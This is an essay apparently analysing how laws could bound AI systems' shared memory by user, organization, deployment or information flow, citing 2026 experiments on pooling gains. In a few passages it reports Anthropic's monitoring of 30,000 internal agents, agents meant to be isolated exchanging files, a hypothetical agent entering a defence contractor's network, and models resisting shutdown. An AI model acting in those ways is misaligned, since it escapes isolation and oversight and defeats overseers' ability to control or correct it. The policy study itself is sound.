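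### Contractors, leavers and mergers

When the consultant who advises both the firm and its main competitor works in the firm's account, the organization rule keeps what the assistant learns there from reaching the competitor's assistant. But if she types the same notes into her own consultancy's assistant, they enter the memory of an organization that may serve hundreds of clients. The rule would allow this unless it treated the consultancy as working for a different organization on each contract.

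When an employee leaves, the firm can cut off her access quickly. Google now lets employers connect Workspace to their own identity systems, so a change in someone's permissions takes effect in real time. Her successor can still use what the assistant learned from her, which the per-user rule would prevent.

The employee may see this differently. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) says that a deployed shared memory would need her consent before others could use her experience, and would have to let her inspect and delete what the system had learned from her. Deletion is difficult to combine with usefulness and access control, which the firm also wants. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared-memory agents at 2,218 points in 91 long conversations and found a consistent tension among the three.

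Biderman hopes that employees will one day take AI skills to their next job, while their old employer keeps its intellectual property. The organization rule would forbid employees to take those skills. An engineer who had spent five years teaching an assistant how he works could still use everything in his own head, but he would have to teach a new assistant from scratch, while his old employer kept the benefit of those five years.

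A merger makes the same transfer happen all at once. If the firm bought a supplier with 800 employees, the experience of 2,800 people could be combined in one memory on the day the sale closed. Forbidding this would be odd when the buyer also acquires the supplier's files and staff. Selling a division is harder. If the firm stored its memory as labelled fragments, it could give the buyer only those from the division's employees. If it had trained one adapter on everybody's work, it would have to hand over a copy of all of it or train a new one.

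### Five employees or a million

If every employee generates 20 notes a working day, a firm of five collects 100 notes a day and a firm of a million collects 20 million. At 250 working days a year, the small firm would need 800 years to match one day at the large one. A rule that treats each firm as a single unit gives large employers a considerable advantage, at least if more notes make a better assistant.

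There are still reasons to treat small and large organizations alike. Each is a single employer with its own secrets, and each can be held responsible for breaking the rule. A large unit can also protect individuals better. Google gives an example from Work Insights, a dashboard that shows how teams use Google's software. A nine-person team is too small to appear separately, but it still counts towards the figures for its 20-person department. In a firm of five, colleagues could easily tell who a note saying "one employee needs Fridays off for dialysis" was about.

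This will seem irrelevant to anyone who wants to slow AI improvement. The obvious reply is to cap the unit's size at, say, 5,000 people, so that the firm of 2,000 could keep one memory but the firm of a million would have to split its staff among at least 200 memories.

But the cap is a new boundary, and nothing about an organization explains why it should be set at 5,000. If 5,000 employees of one company may pool their experience, it is hard to see why 100 repair shops with 50 employees each may not. Arbitrary thresholds can still make workable law. In the United States, the Family and Medical Leave Act covers private employers with 50 or more employees, and that threshold works without a firm of 49 being fundamentally different. The organization would also remain useful for deciding who is responsible and whose secrets to keep separate.

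As with the per-user rule, a better cap would count the experience itself, for instance in tokens of conversation that feed the memory, rather than the number of employees. Five people running 10,000 agents could gather more experience than a conventional firm of 2,000 people. With that cap, the organization would just be a convenient place to measure experience.

### What the firm of 2,000 could do

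If the whole organization shared one memory, the buyer's note could reach everyone at the firm, including the engineer. The planning system and the wiki editor could use it too, whoever they were working for.

The customer-service system could also learn from every customer, since it works for the firm. Once one instance found the fix for older routers, all 5,000 could use it, and the firm's assistant could suggest it to the people who write the manual. This rule would not keep one customer's personal details out of another's conversation, so that protection would have to come from privacy law.

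The supplier of the customer-service system could not pass the fix to another retailer that sells the same router. That retailer's customers would keep resetting their routers until its own system found the fix or someone published it.

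## The case for the deployment: common scratchpads and thousands of instances

How an AI system behaves depends on its weights, its instructions, the tools it can call and the memory it can read, and the operator chooses all of these. The firm's customer-service and planning systems could run on the same model and still behave quite differently, because the firm set them up for different jobs. A customer decides what one conversation is about but has no say in how the system handles the next one. This is the main reason to attach the rule to the running system, whoever its users are:

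What a system keeps from its work in one deployment may change its later behaviour only in that same deployment.

All 5,000 customer-service instances could then share what they learn. The firm already treats them as one system when it changes their instructions. If a technician adds a line about older routers, every instance reads it in its next conversation. A line that one instance adds to a shared memory would reach the others in much the same way.

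An operator can also apply the rule without knowing who is asking. A per-user rule is hard to apply when eight clerks share one login or a service account sorts invoices at night, but a deployment stays the same whoever signs in. The operator can list its deployments from its own settings and bills.

Shared memory makes testing easier too. If a million customers each have a separate memory, the operator is running a million slightly different systems, and a test of one reveals little about the others. With a single memory, a tester can copy the whole system as it stands on Monday and try difficult requests on it. If Tuesday's version does worse, the operator can go back to Monday's.

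A deployment boundary appeals to someone who wants to slow AI improvement because it keeps lessons from one kind of work out of another. A customer-service system that learns from 100,000 conversations a day gets better at fixing routers, but a separate planning system gains nothing. But some deployments already do almost every kind of work. ChatGPT could pool what it learns from all its users, on every subject, and still stay within the boundary.

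### One application or everything under common control

"Deployment" can be read narrowly, as a single application isolated from the operator's other applications, or widely, as one system that includes everything under common control. The two readings differ only when an operator has more than one application.

| Who would share memory | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's 5,000 customer-service instances | Allowed | Allowed |
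| The firm's customer-service system and its planning system | Forbidden | Allowed |
| All conversations in ChatGPT | Allowed | Allowed |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products | Forbidden | Allowed |

The wide reading permits more than the organization rule. It does not depend on whom a system works for, so it cannot include the amendment that would stop OpenAI from pooling its personal users' memories.

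Still, the wide reading is stricter when a law sets a limit for each system. If each system could learn from at most a million conversations a year, an operator with 30 applications could use 30 million under the narrow reading but only one million under the wide one. A drafter could sensibly use the narrow reading to decide where a memory may go and the wide reading to count how much one operator has collected.

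The narrow reading needs a test for what counts as one application. Requiring identical instructions would be too strict, since the 12 planning agents have different instructions but exist to work together. A common purpose fits them better, but purposes are easy to describe broadly. An operator might treat repairs, sales and debt collection as three applications, or as a single one called "customer service".

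Many applications also contain other companies' agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes a typical multi-agent system as one in which a primary agent splits a request into subtasks and delegates them to specialized agents that different companies may have built. She argues that those now writing liability rules for AI agents assume a single agent. Someone writing a memory rule could make the same mistake. If the firm's planning system hires a freight company's booking agent, that agent works inside the firm's deployment but also belongs to the freight company's. The firm could reasonably let the agent write to its scratchpad but take nothing back, although the freight company would still need a record of what it had agreed to carry.

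It can be unclear who the operator is. A supplier may run customer-service software for 100 retailers, each of which writes its own instructions. If the supplier counts as the operator, the wide reading lets it pool what it learns from all 100. If each retailer counts as an operator, memories can be pooled only within a single retailer. The retailer seems the better choice because it decides what the system is for, but only the supplier could combine the memories.

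### How agents share a scratchpad

Each of the firm's 12 planning agents has its own context and cannot see what the others are reading. When the firm asks for April's plan, one agent divides the work and writes a list of tasks in the scratchpad. A sales agent reads the order book and adds that the firm will need 400 pumps by the 20th. The software copies the relevant part of the scratchpad into the staffing agent's context before that agent's next step, so it sees the figure and proposes two Sunday shifts. The budget agent objects that Sunday pay would exceed the overtime limit, so the staffing agent tries Saturdays instead.

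If the staffing agent fills its context halfway through its task, the software can stop it and start a new instance, which reads the scratchpad and continues the work. The scratchpad may therefore outlast every agent that has written in it.

If the firm erases the scratchpad when April's plan is finished, May's agents start where April's did. Ding and colleagues point out that this makes an agent much easier to reason about. Its designers can judge it on one task by checking that the instructions are clean and that it has permission for every tool it calls. If the firm keeps the scratchpad, the designers also have to consider everything that earlier agents wrote.

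If May's staffing agent could read April's scratchpad, it would try Saturdays first and finish sooner. But it might also respect an overtime limit that the firm had since raised. Ding and colleagues warn that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. In their terms, a planning system that works one day a month is "always-on" if it keeps its scratchpad, but running around the clock doesn't make a system "always-on" if it forgets each task.

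Erasing the scratchpad leaves April's finished schedule in the firm's files, where May's agents will probably read it and see the Saturday shifts. If the staffing agent hired temporary workers, their contracts remain as well. A rule could hardly forbid the firm to keep the schedule it asked for. It could require the firm to delete the failed attempts and the agents' comments on them, which probably contain most of the lessons. But an agent might then add a column of comments to the schedule, which the firm would keep.

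This suggests a compromise that is stricter than the deployment rule. Agents could share everything during a task and carry only the finished work to the next one. The 12 planning agents could still coordinate but could not build up experience over the months or turn it into a skill library.

### When a long task becomes permanent memory

The compromise depends on tasks having an end, as "produce April's schedule" does. An instruction like "keep the schedule up to date" has no end, so its scratchpad could stay open for years and become, in effect, a permanent memory.

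A rule written for tasks that finish within a day could also go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, found that Claude Mythos Preview could do work that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The model itself may take more or less time.

The simplest solution is a deadline, such as erasing every scratchpad after 30 days. This would suit a monthly plan but not a two-year construction project, whose agents would keep forgetting what the ground survey had found. A deadline is also a poor measure of how much the agents learn. Working continuously at 4,000 words an hour each, 12 agents would process about 35 million words in 30 days, while 5,000 agents would process 40 million in two hours.

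A better test is whether someone specified at the start what would finish the task. The construction project and April's schedule would pass, but "run customer service" would fail. The operator could still choose an end point ten years away, so the rule would also need a maximum length, perhaps with an extension for projects where the operator can show a reason.

It also matters whether the agents use the scratchpad for more than one case. Suppose the customer-service instances open a scratchpad at noon and erase it at six. If they use it to help the 300th customer with what one of them learned from the first, it is working as memory, even though it lasts only an afternoon. A scratchpad should therefore count as temporary only while agents use it for one job with a stated end.

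The remaining question is what counts as one job. A delivery schedule is fairly easy to recognize as one job. Research is harder, because each experiment leads to the next and nobody knows at the start which result will finish the work.

### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

Anthropic's research and engineering is a real case of one operator with thousands of instances and no outside customers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing this work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

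A per-user rule would divide these agents' memory among the employees who set them to work. That could be difficult when an agent starts other agents, or when several teams depend on the same result. Under the deployment rule, all 30,000 could share a memory, because they have one operator and apparently one platform. The narrow reading might still separate agents that repair software from agents that design experiments, if those count as different applications. Under the wide reading, even the public versions of Claude could draw on what the internal agents learned.

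The number of agents does not show how much they share. If they shared one memory, an agent that found a faster way to train a model could pass it to the 29,999 others the same day. Anthropic says that delegating AI development to AI systems is already speeding up its work. Someone who wants to slow AI improvement would want a memory rule to restrict this platform before any customer-service system, but the deployment rule would probably not restrict it. This is a serious objection to using the deployment as the only boundary.

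Anthropic's monitoring illustrates why the deployment is attractive as a unit of responsibility. The company says a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic designed the monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which an inspector who looked at only one employee's agents could miss. But the company can watch all its agents together without letting them share a memory, so the monitoring is a better argument for making operators responsible for whole deployments than for letting deployments pool what they learn.

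An operator may also be wrong about which of its agents are separate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and files. A regulator would therefore need tests of whether groups of agents are separate, as well as the operator's account of its system.

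The firm's customer-service system also has thousands of instances, but most of them are talking to different people. The deployment rule doesn't distinguish between users, so it treats this system just like Anthropic's platform. As under the organization rule, the firm would have to rely on privacy law to keep one customer's details from another. The deployment rule also lets any customer contribute to the memory. The firm can discipline an employee who keeps telling the assistant something false, but it may never identify a customer who does the same.

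### Counting operators or counting agents

It might help to know how many AI agents there really are among 5,000 instances. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) examines a similar question about liability. In its hypothetical example, a person accepts Claude's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which work with agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible or how many there were.

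Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banks have to know whose money they are moving. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They want thick identity because they think the law will need to give AI agents incentives directly, for instance by taking away resources. They also think a penalty deters an agent only if it affects that agent's goals.

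They explain the difference with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if both are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish them together. Although the twins have two bodies, whether the law should count them as one or two depends on their goals.

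To confine memory to a deployment, a regulator mostly needs thin identity, meaning which operator and application each instance belongs to. Whether the instances amount to one agent or 5,000 doesn't matter. The regulator should also avoid counting instances, since an operator can start or stop thousands of them in minutes, and copies that exist for a few seconds would count as much as agents that run for a year.

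Even thin identity takes some work to establish. Arbel and colleagues expect people to obscure which agents are theirs, because anyone who uses an AI might be liable for what it does. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate that identifies the company. A memory rule could use similar certificates without requiring A-corps. If every instance had to present its deployment's certificate before it read or wrote a shared note, the operator would have a record of which applications had used which memories.

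Thick identity would put the boundary in a different place, but not obviously a better one. The budget agent and the staffing agent have partly opposed goals, so they might count as two agents, yet the scratchpad is useful because they can argue in it. *different senses in which two ais can be the same* gives a related example, in which training rewards one model differently for writing code and for criticizing it. It might be useful to treat the model as a different agent in each role, but a memory boundary between the two roles would stop the critic's objections from improving the code.

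A rule that let each agent keep one memory could also be circular. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an agent may consist of more than a model's weights, and that shared memory may be part of what makes it one agent. If so, the rule would permit any amount of sharing, because sharing memory could itself turn separate instances into one agent.

Thick identity raises a doubt about how much a memory boundary can separate copies of a model. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models that a computer held their only copy. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves, although the warning may only have made the shutdown seem more important. If that reading is right, two copies in different deployments could pursue the same ends without sharing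 notes, so a memory rule would keep them from learning from each other but would not make them independent.

### What each reading would allow the firm

On the narrow reading, the firm's four deployments would have four separate memories. The buyer's note about the supplier's Thursday deadline could still reach the engineer, because they both use the company-wide assistant. But the planning system could not use the note and might schedule an order for Thursday afternoon. The buyer would have to enter the deadline in the planning system separately, which she would not have to do under the per-user rule.

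The 12 planning agents could keep their scratchpad from one month to the next. The wiki editor could use what it learned from one team when it worked for the other 39. All 5,000 customer-service instances could share the fix for older routers, but the assistant could not suggest it to the people who write the manual.

The wide reading would remove the walls between the 4 deployments, so the firm could do almost everything that the organization rule allows. The two rules would differ mainly if the law treated the supplier of the customer-service system as its operator. The supplier could then pass the router fix to the other retailer, but the firm's own assistant could not use it, because a different company runs the assistant.

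## The case for regulating what crosses the boundary instead of who is inside it

The fix for older routers reveals nothing about any customer, but a boundary around a user, an organization or a deployment would prevent it from being shared outside that boundary. Each boundary also allows any information to be shared within it. Under the organization rule, the engineer's assistant could use the buyer's note about a supplier's deadline, but also her remark that she needs Fridays off for dialysis.

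Those dissatisfied with boundaries based on membership can instead regulate what passes from one person's interactions into the system's work for others. Such a rule might sort memories by content, limit how much one person's experience can influence what others get, depend on the context of each transfer, or cap the number of people whose experience shapes one instance.

### Sharing procedures and keeping preferences private

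A procedure describes how to do a task, while a preference describes how a particular person wants it done. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of employees who use AI to write code. One employee's way of solving a coding problem may help the others, but her naming conventions are a personal preference. The paper's memory system, ShareMem, shares procedures among users and keeps each user's preferences separate.

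Suppose the engineer has his assistant prepare a stock report in euros. Afterwards, a language model updates his private collection of procedures. The model is instructed to replace specific values with slots, so the entry might read "check which currency the user wants, then total by supplier". A second step compares any change with the shared collection and decides whether to add, replace or remove an entry there. When the buyer asks for a similar report, the software picks up to five procedures from her own collection and the shared one. To fill in the currency, the assistant can search her preferences at the start and again halfway through the job, but it cannot open the engineer's preferences.

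This separation suits privacy well. Keeping users' preferences apart is also safer than labelling them, since in one of the experiments agents sometimes applied other users' preferences despite labels and instructions not to. But the separation depends on a language model removing the right details. "When planning around a colleague's dialysis, avoid Fridays" has the form of a procedure, but everyone in a small team would know whose dialysis it was. Hu and colleagues recommend that real deployments require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

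Many useful memories are neither procedures nor preferences. The supplier's Thursday deadline, for example, is a fact about the supplier. If the language model replaced it with a slot, the engineer's assistant would read in the shared entry that it should check the deadline before ordering, but would find no deadline in the engineer's own memory. Ding and colleagues use a longer list, in which a stored item may be evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment. A drafter could allow evidence about the outside world to cross the boundary along with skills. Someone would then have to separate facts about suppliers from facts about people, which is difficult when a supplier is one person.

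Sorting by content does little about errors, because it lets through wrong procedures as well as correct ones. It may even make errors worse, since it would spread skills, and Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can replay a skill from one successful attempt in a situation where it no longer fits.

### Why privacy and slower improvement need opposite rules

Removing a customer's details from the router lesson makes it safer to share and more useful, because an instance can then apply it to any customer with the same router. When Hu and colleagues shared procedures in this way, average performance was higher than with private memory on all three of their benchmarks. A preference, by contrast, mostly improves service for the person who holds it.

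Someone who wanted to slow AI improvement would therefore reverse the content rule, confining procedures and letting preferences cross between users. That rule would protect privacy poorly, because it would let the firm disclose the buyer's dialysis to anyone while stopping it from reusing a router fix for the next customer. A legislature could adopt both rules, but then very little could cross between users, and the result would be close to the per-user rule.

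This distinction has exceptions. Preferences from a million people show what people in general want, which would help a system serve strangers. Some procedures, such as the firm's method for pricing pumps, are secrets, and a rule that protected the firm's secrets would keep them inside the firm.

A drafter could also confine only the procedures that matter most for dangerous kinds of improvement, such as how to train an AI model or break into a computer. This is the most promising content rule for someone who wants to slow AI down. It would restrict what Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents could pass to one another without affecting customer service. But much of what makes an agent better at research is general. An agent could learn to run the quick test before the slow one from repairing a router or from training a model, and a list of forbidden subjects would not block that lesson.

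### Human review of shared lessons

The obvious way to serve both purposes is to have a person read each lesson before other instances can use it. The reviewer could remove personal details, check whether the advice works and hold back anything on a forbidden subject. However, the system could then learn from many people only as fast as reviewers could read the lessons.

Lessons may still spread quickly if people review each one. Suppose one in a hundred of the customer-service system's 100,000 daily conversations produces a lesson, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each. The firm would need about 33 hours of review a day, which five people could provide. Their salaries would be a small cost at that scale, and each lesson would reach the other instances about a day late. To slow the system much, a regulator would have to limit how many lessons could pass, and that limit would then matter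 more than the reviewers.

In two minutes, a reviewer can notice a name in a lesson but can't find an old router and test the fix it describes. Judging what a lesson adds to the system's abilities is even harder. Each lesson may look harmless, and the improvement may come from having thousands of them, so a reviewer who sees one at a time never has a good reason to refuse.

Reviewers employed by the operator also have an incentive to approve lessons that improve its product. Outside reviewers would be more independent, but they might have to read the customer's conversation to check whether a lesson still identified someone, and that would create a new privacy problem. If the operator fine-tunes the model on conversations, there is no written lesson to review.

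Review works best when the aim is to protect privacy or catch errors and there are few lessons to review. When the aim is to slow improvement, review is mainly a way to enforce a limit that someone else has to set.

### Forbidding any influence

A stricter flow rule forbids a memory from affecting other people at all, whatever it contains. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a precise definition of this property, called noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees.

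The lecture slides in Purdue University's *Noninterference* express this with sequences of commands. Let w be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence after removing every command from a group G. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees once the system has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with another group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

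out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u).

If G is the buyer and H is everyone else, this definition is the per-user rule applied to what she tells the assistant. A tester could run one copy of the assistant with her conversations and another without them, then compare the replies to the engineer. A language model's replies are partly random, so the tester would have to compare how often each reply came up. Even a long series of tests could not cover every sequence the definition includes. The Purdue slides call the definition elegant but say it may be hard to apply to real systems.

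Noninterference has an advantage over a list of members because it can work in one direction. SRI reports that noninterference has been successful in military security, where information may pass up to people with higher clearance but not down from them. Similarly, the firm could let its technicians' handbook shape customer service but keep each customer's messages from affecting anyone else. An attacker posing as a customer could then corrupt only the memory that serves his own account.

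The definition also distinguishes documents that people write from memories that they only approve. If a technician types the router fix into the handbook, his command remains when the tester removes the customer's messages, and other customers still get the fix. If he only clicks "approve" on a lesson the system wrote, removing the messages leaves him with nothing to approve, and other customers get a different answer. Noninterference would therefore forbid the approved lesson, although a technician could get around this by copying the lesson into the handbook word for word.

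As a privacy rule, noninterference is much stricter than most people need. It blocks the router lesson even if 3,000 customers have reported the same thing and nobody could learn anything about any one customer from it.

### Allowing a small, measured influence

Differential privacy relaxes noninterference by allowing each person a small influence and putting a number on it. Let M be the process that turns everybody's conversations into what the system does for other people. Take two sets of conversations, D and D′, that differ only in what one person contributed. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of outcomes S,

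Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the person has no influence. At ε = 0.1, one person's conversations can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1. If the assistant would recommend a certain supplier to the engineer 1% of the time without the buyer's conversations, those conversations could raise that to at most about 1.1%.

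Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose the customer-service system counts the customers whose routers worked after the update, each only once, and adds noise that is typically about 10 in either direction, which gives ε = 0.1 for one such count. It shares the lesson if the result is over 200. If the update worked for 3,000 customers, the system will share the lesson whether or not any particular customer took part. It will almost certainly not share the buyer's deadline, which only she has reported. The designer also has to word the lesson carefully, because one that copied a customer's description could identify him even if thousands of others had confirmed the fix.

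The protection weakens as the system keeps learning from the same people. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each can add up to ε = 1. It reports a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, although many real systems have used values up to 20. At ε = 0.1 per lesson, an assistant that draws a new lesson from the same employees every day would pass 1 in under two weeks.

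### Choosing whom the mathematics protects

Differential privacy also requires the designer to decide what D and D′ may differ by. Near and Darais call this the unit of privacy and consider it in many ways more important than ε. In their example, a customer bought 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a shop sold in October. If the unit is a single purchase, someone who sees the shop's figures may be unable to tell whether she bought any particular latte but could still work out that she bought hundreds. If the unit is the user, the guarantee covers all her purchases together.

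If a single record in AI memory is one conversation, protecting each record separately could hide that the buyer mentioned dialysis on a given Friday but not that she mentions it every week. A limit on each person's contributions that resets every month similarly fails to protect a pattern that continues from month to month. Near and Darais recommend protecting the user by default.

Even that may not protect a group. When k people's conversations change together, the bound weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). Each of the firm's teams has 50 people, so a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each employee becomes ε = 5 for a team. The most an outcome's probability can change rises from a factor of about 1.1 to about 148. If the whole team talked about the same supplier, the guarantee would allow a recommendation with a 1% chance to become almost certain. This is only an upper limit, so the real effect could be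 much smaller.

Some weakening is desirable, because a system that 50 people together could hardly influence would learn very little. But the team may have a secret of its own, such as an unannounced pump. To give the team the protection that each employee had, the designer would have to set ε at 0.002 per person, which would raise the typical noise in a count from 10 to 500. Protecting all 2,000 employees as a group would require an ε of 0.00005 and raise the noise to about 20,000.

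Near and Darais list only events and users as common units of protection, but a supplier that pools lessons from many firms would have to consider protecting each firm. A flow rule therefore still has to specify whether it protects the user, the team or the organization.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. One account that reports a false fix has little effect on the count, but an attacker who controls 50 accounts can have as much effect as a team of 50. A single honest customer who knows that a fix is dangerous has as little influence as an attacker with one account.

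Differential privacy would do little to slow improvement, because it limits what the system learns from each person but not what it learns in total. It even favours large pools, since noise of 10 can make a count of 20 useless but hardly affects a count of 3,000. A company with a million customers can therefore protect their privacy and still learn a great deal, while a firm of five would learn almost nothing.

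### Whether a flow fits its context

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, argues that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately, not simply on whether it stays secret. Her theory, contextual integrity, describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. Under the norms of medicine, a patient expects her doctor to discuss her symptoms with a specialist but not with her employer, even though the information is the same.

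If the buyer tells the assistant about her dialysis so that it will keep her Fridays free, the assistant can reasonably pass this information to the planning system that sets her shifts. It should not use the information when helping her with a presentation or helping the engineer order parts. An organization rule permits all three uses, and a per-user rule permits using the information for the presentation. Contextual integrity explains better than either rule why people object to some of these uses.

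This approach is harder to apply where people have no settled expectations. Customers expect a repair technician to learn from one job and do better on the next. They may feel differently about 5,000 instances learning from every complaint at once, but until recently nobody had a reason to form a view. At 100,000 conversations a day, a language model would probably also have to judge each flow of information. The model in Johnson and colleagues' test mislabelled 4% of memories when the only labels were public and private.

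Contextual integrity offers little help with the other purposes. Information can flow appropriately even when it carries a wrong deadline from a buyer to an engineer or makes the whole system more capable. Someone who wants to slow AI improvement could propose a new norm against systems learning from so many people, but they would have to justify it by the dangers of AI, not by what customers expect of a repair service.

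### Capping the number of contributors

A regulator could instead limit how many people's experience may shape any one instance. With a cap of 50, an instance could use memories from any 50 people, even if they worked for different firms. Each memory would need a list of everyone whose interactions contributed to it, and a page condensed from 12 people's notes would count as 12 people toward the cap. A model fine-tuned on conversations with 2,000 employees would exceed the cap.

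Because one person may run hundreds of agents, the rule would also need to limit how much each contributor supplies. Near and Darais describe a suitable technique that keeps only a fixed number of events from each user. A rule that allowed 50 contributors and 100 conversations from each would limit an instance to 5,000 conversations. Without it, the firm's customer-service system could draw on 100,000 from a single day. Such a limit addresses the speed of improvement much more directly than rules about content or context.

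But it puts privacy and slower improvement in conflict again. A lesson is easier to trace to someone if few people contributed to it, so a privacy rule might require at least 20 contributors to each lesson. If each instance were also capped at 50 people, it could produce only two lessons, unless some people contributed to more than one.

The cap would not do much about errors either. It limits how many people can influence one instance, but one person could still influence any number of instances, so the same false record could reach all 5,000. Limiting the damage would require a separate cap on how many other people each contributor can affect.

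Counting contributors by instance also leaves a large gap. If each of the 5,000 instances learned from a different 50 customers, together they would hold lessons from 250,000. The firm could then send each caller to an instance that had already learned about the caller's model of router, so the cap could give operators a reason to restructure. A cap on the whole deployment would close this gap, but the regulator would again have to define a deployment.

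The right level for a cap depends on how much each additional contributor adds. If one customer in ten can supply the router fix, a cap of 50 contributors picked at random will hardly slow the system down, because the group will almost certainly include someone who knows the fix. If only one in 10,000 can, an instance with the same cap has about a 0.5% chance of learning it.

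## How much an AI system gains by pooling many users' experience

If an assistant learns little more from many people than from one, the choice of whether to bound memory by user, organization or deployment matters for privacy and errors but has little effect on capability. If pooling adds a lot but the first 50 people supply nearly all of the gain, limiting memory to each user would slow the system's learning, while limiting it to each organization would not. Researchers began to measure this seriously in 2026, mostly with a few dozen simulated users or fewer.

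### What other people's procedures add to a user's own memory

The most direct comparison comes from Hu and colleagues, whose ShareMem system shares procedures between users and keeps preferences private. They compared agents with no memory, agents with memory drawn only from their own user, and agents with that memory plus procedures learned from other users. Agents with memory were limited to five procedures at a time, with or without sharing, so the shared version had no advantage from reading more text.

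They used three benchmarks. On Mind2Web, an agent must choose the right button or field and the right action at each step of tasks recorded on real websites. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 users who order deliveries, visit shops and book travel, and whose preferences change over time. MemoryCode tests whether an agent still follows coding instructions from earlier sessions. The scores below are out of 100 and are for Qwen 3.6-27B, one of the four models they tested. The last column gives the range across all four.

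| Benchmark | No memory | Own user's memory | With others' procedures | Points gained from sharing, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| MemoryCode | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 0.16 to 2.91 |

Most of the improvement came from the user's own memory. On VitaBench, Qwen gained 20 points from that memory, nearly all of it from preferences, and two more from other people's procedures. If memory were kept separate for each user, Qwen would lose only those two points. The two gains were closer in size on Mind2Web, which has no preferences to look up.

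The Mind2Web gains also come from a setup that favours sharing. Hu and colleagues divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that each user was tested on websites that only other users had experience of. When they redivided the same tasks so that users had their own experience of the website for about half the test tasks, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When users had it for 99% of the test tasks, the gain was −0.13. The pool drew on 1,009 training tasks and each user had about 50, so twenty times as much experience added nothing when users already knew nearly all the websites they were tested on.

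The benefit of sharing also depends on the quality of the experience. The procedures in the main Mind2Web test came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with agents' own attempts, including mistakes, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. A deployed assistant learns mostly from its own attempts. It can keep only the successful ones, as the agents did on VitaBench, but then it needs a way to identify them. This is easier for a customer-service system, which can ask whether the router works now, than for a planning system, which may never find out whether April's schedule was a good one.

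### Eight users over six days

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated something closer to a working deployment, with eight users over six days. During the day, the users' agents attempted tasks from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long computer tasks, and drew on a shared skill library. At night, another agent compared the successful and failed attempts that had used each skill, then rewrote the skill, created a new one or made no change. The system tested the old and new versions on tasks from that day and kept the new version only if it did better. Ma and colleagues report results for four of the benchmark's six kinds of task.

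| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | Part of the gain that followed a night with no new or revised skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 6.3 | 0 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The last column shows that the same skills scored 24% on the safety tasks one day and 32% the next, so some of the reported improvement seems to be chance. Because the daily results carry forward the best skill library found so far, a lucky run can raise the score permanently, while an unlucky run doesn't lower it.

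Ma and colleagues argue that learning needs several users, because seeing a skill work for one person and fail for another shows its limits. That is plausible, but they did not compare their eight users with one user who ran eight times as many sessions. One skill the system accepted is to check that a file exists before opening it. A single user would probably have run into a missing file within a few days.

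### Pooling or just more practice

Other experiments compare agents that share with agents that learn alone, but the agents that share usually get more experience too. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), three agents exchanged edits to their skill libraries through a server. Across 20 families of tasks, three identical agents succeeded 45.8% of the time when they exchanged edits and 37.4% when each learned alone. The agents that exchanged edits could learn from three sets of attempts instead of one, and only they had an additional agent on the server to revise their libraries.

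Tailoring the library to each model may matter as much as sharing it. On five of the task families, Yang and colleagues also gave three different models one common library. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 48.8% of the tasks with the common library, the same as when it learned alone, and 58.5% with a library tailored to it.

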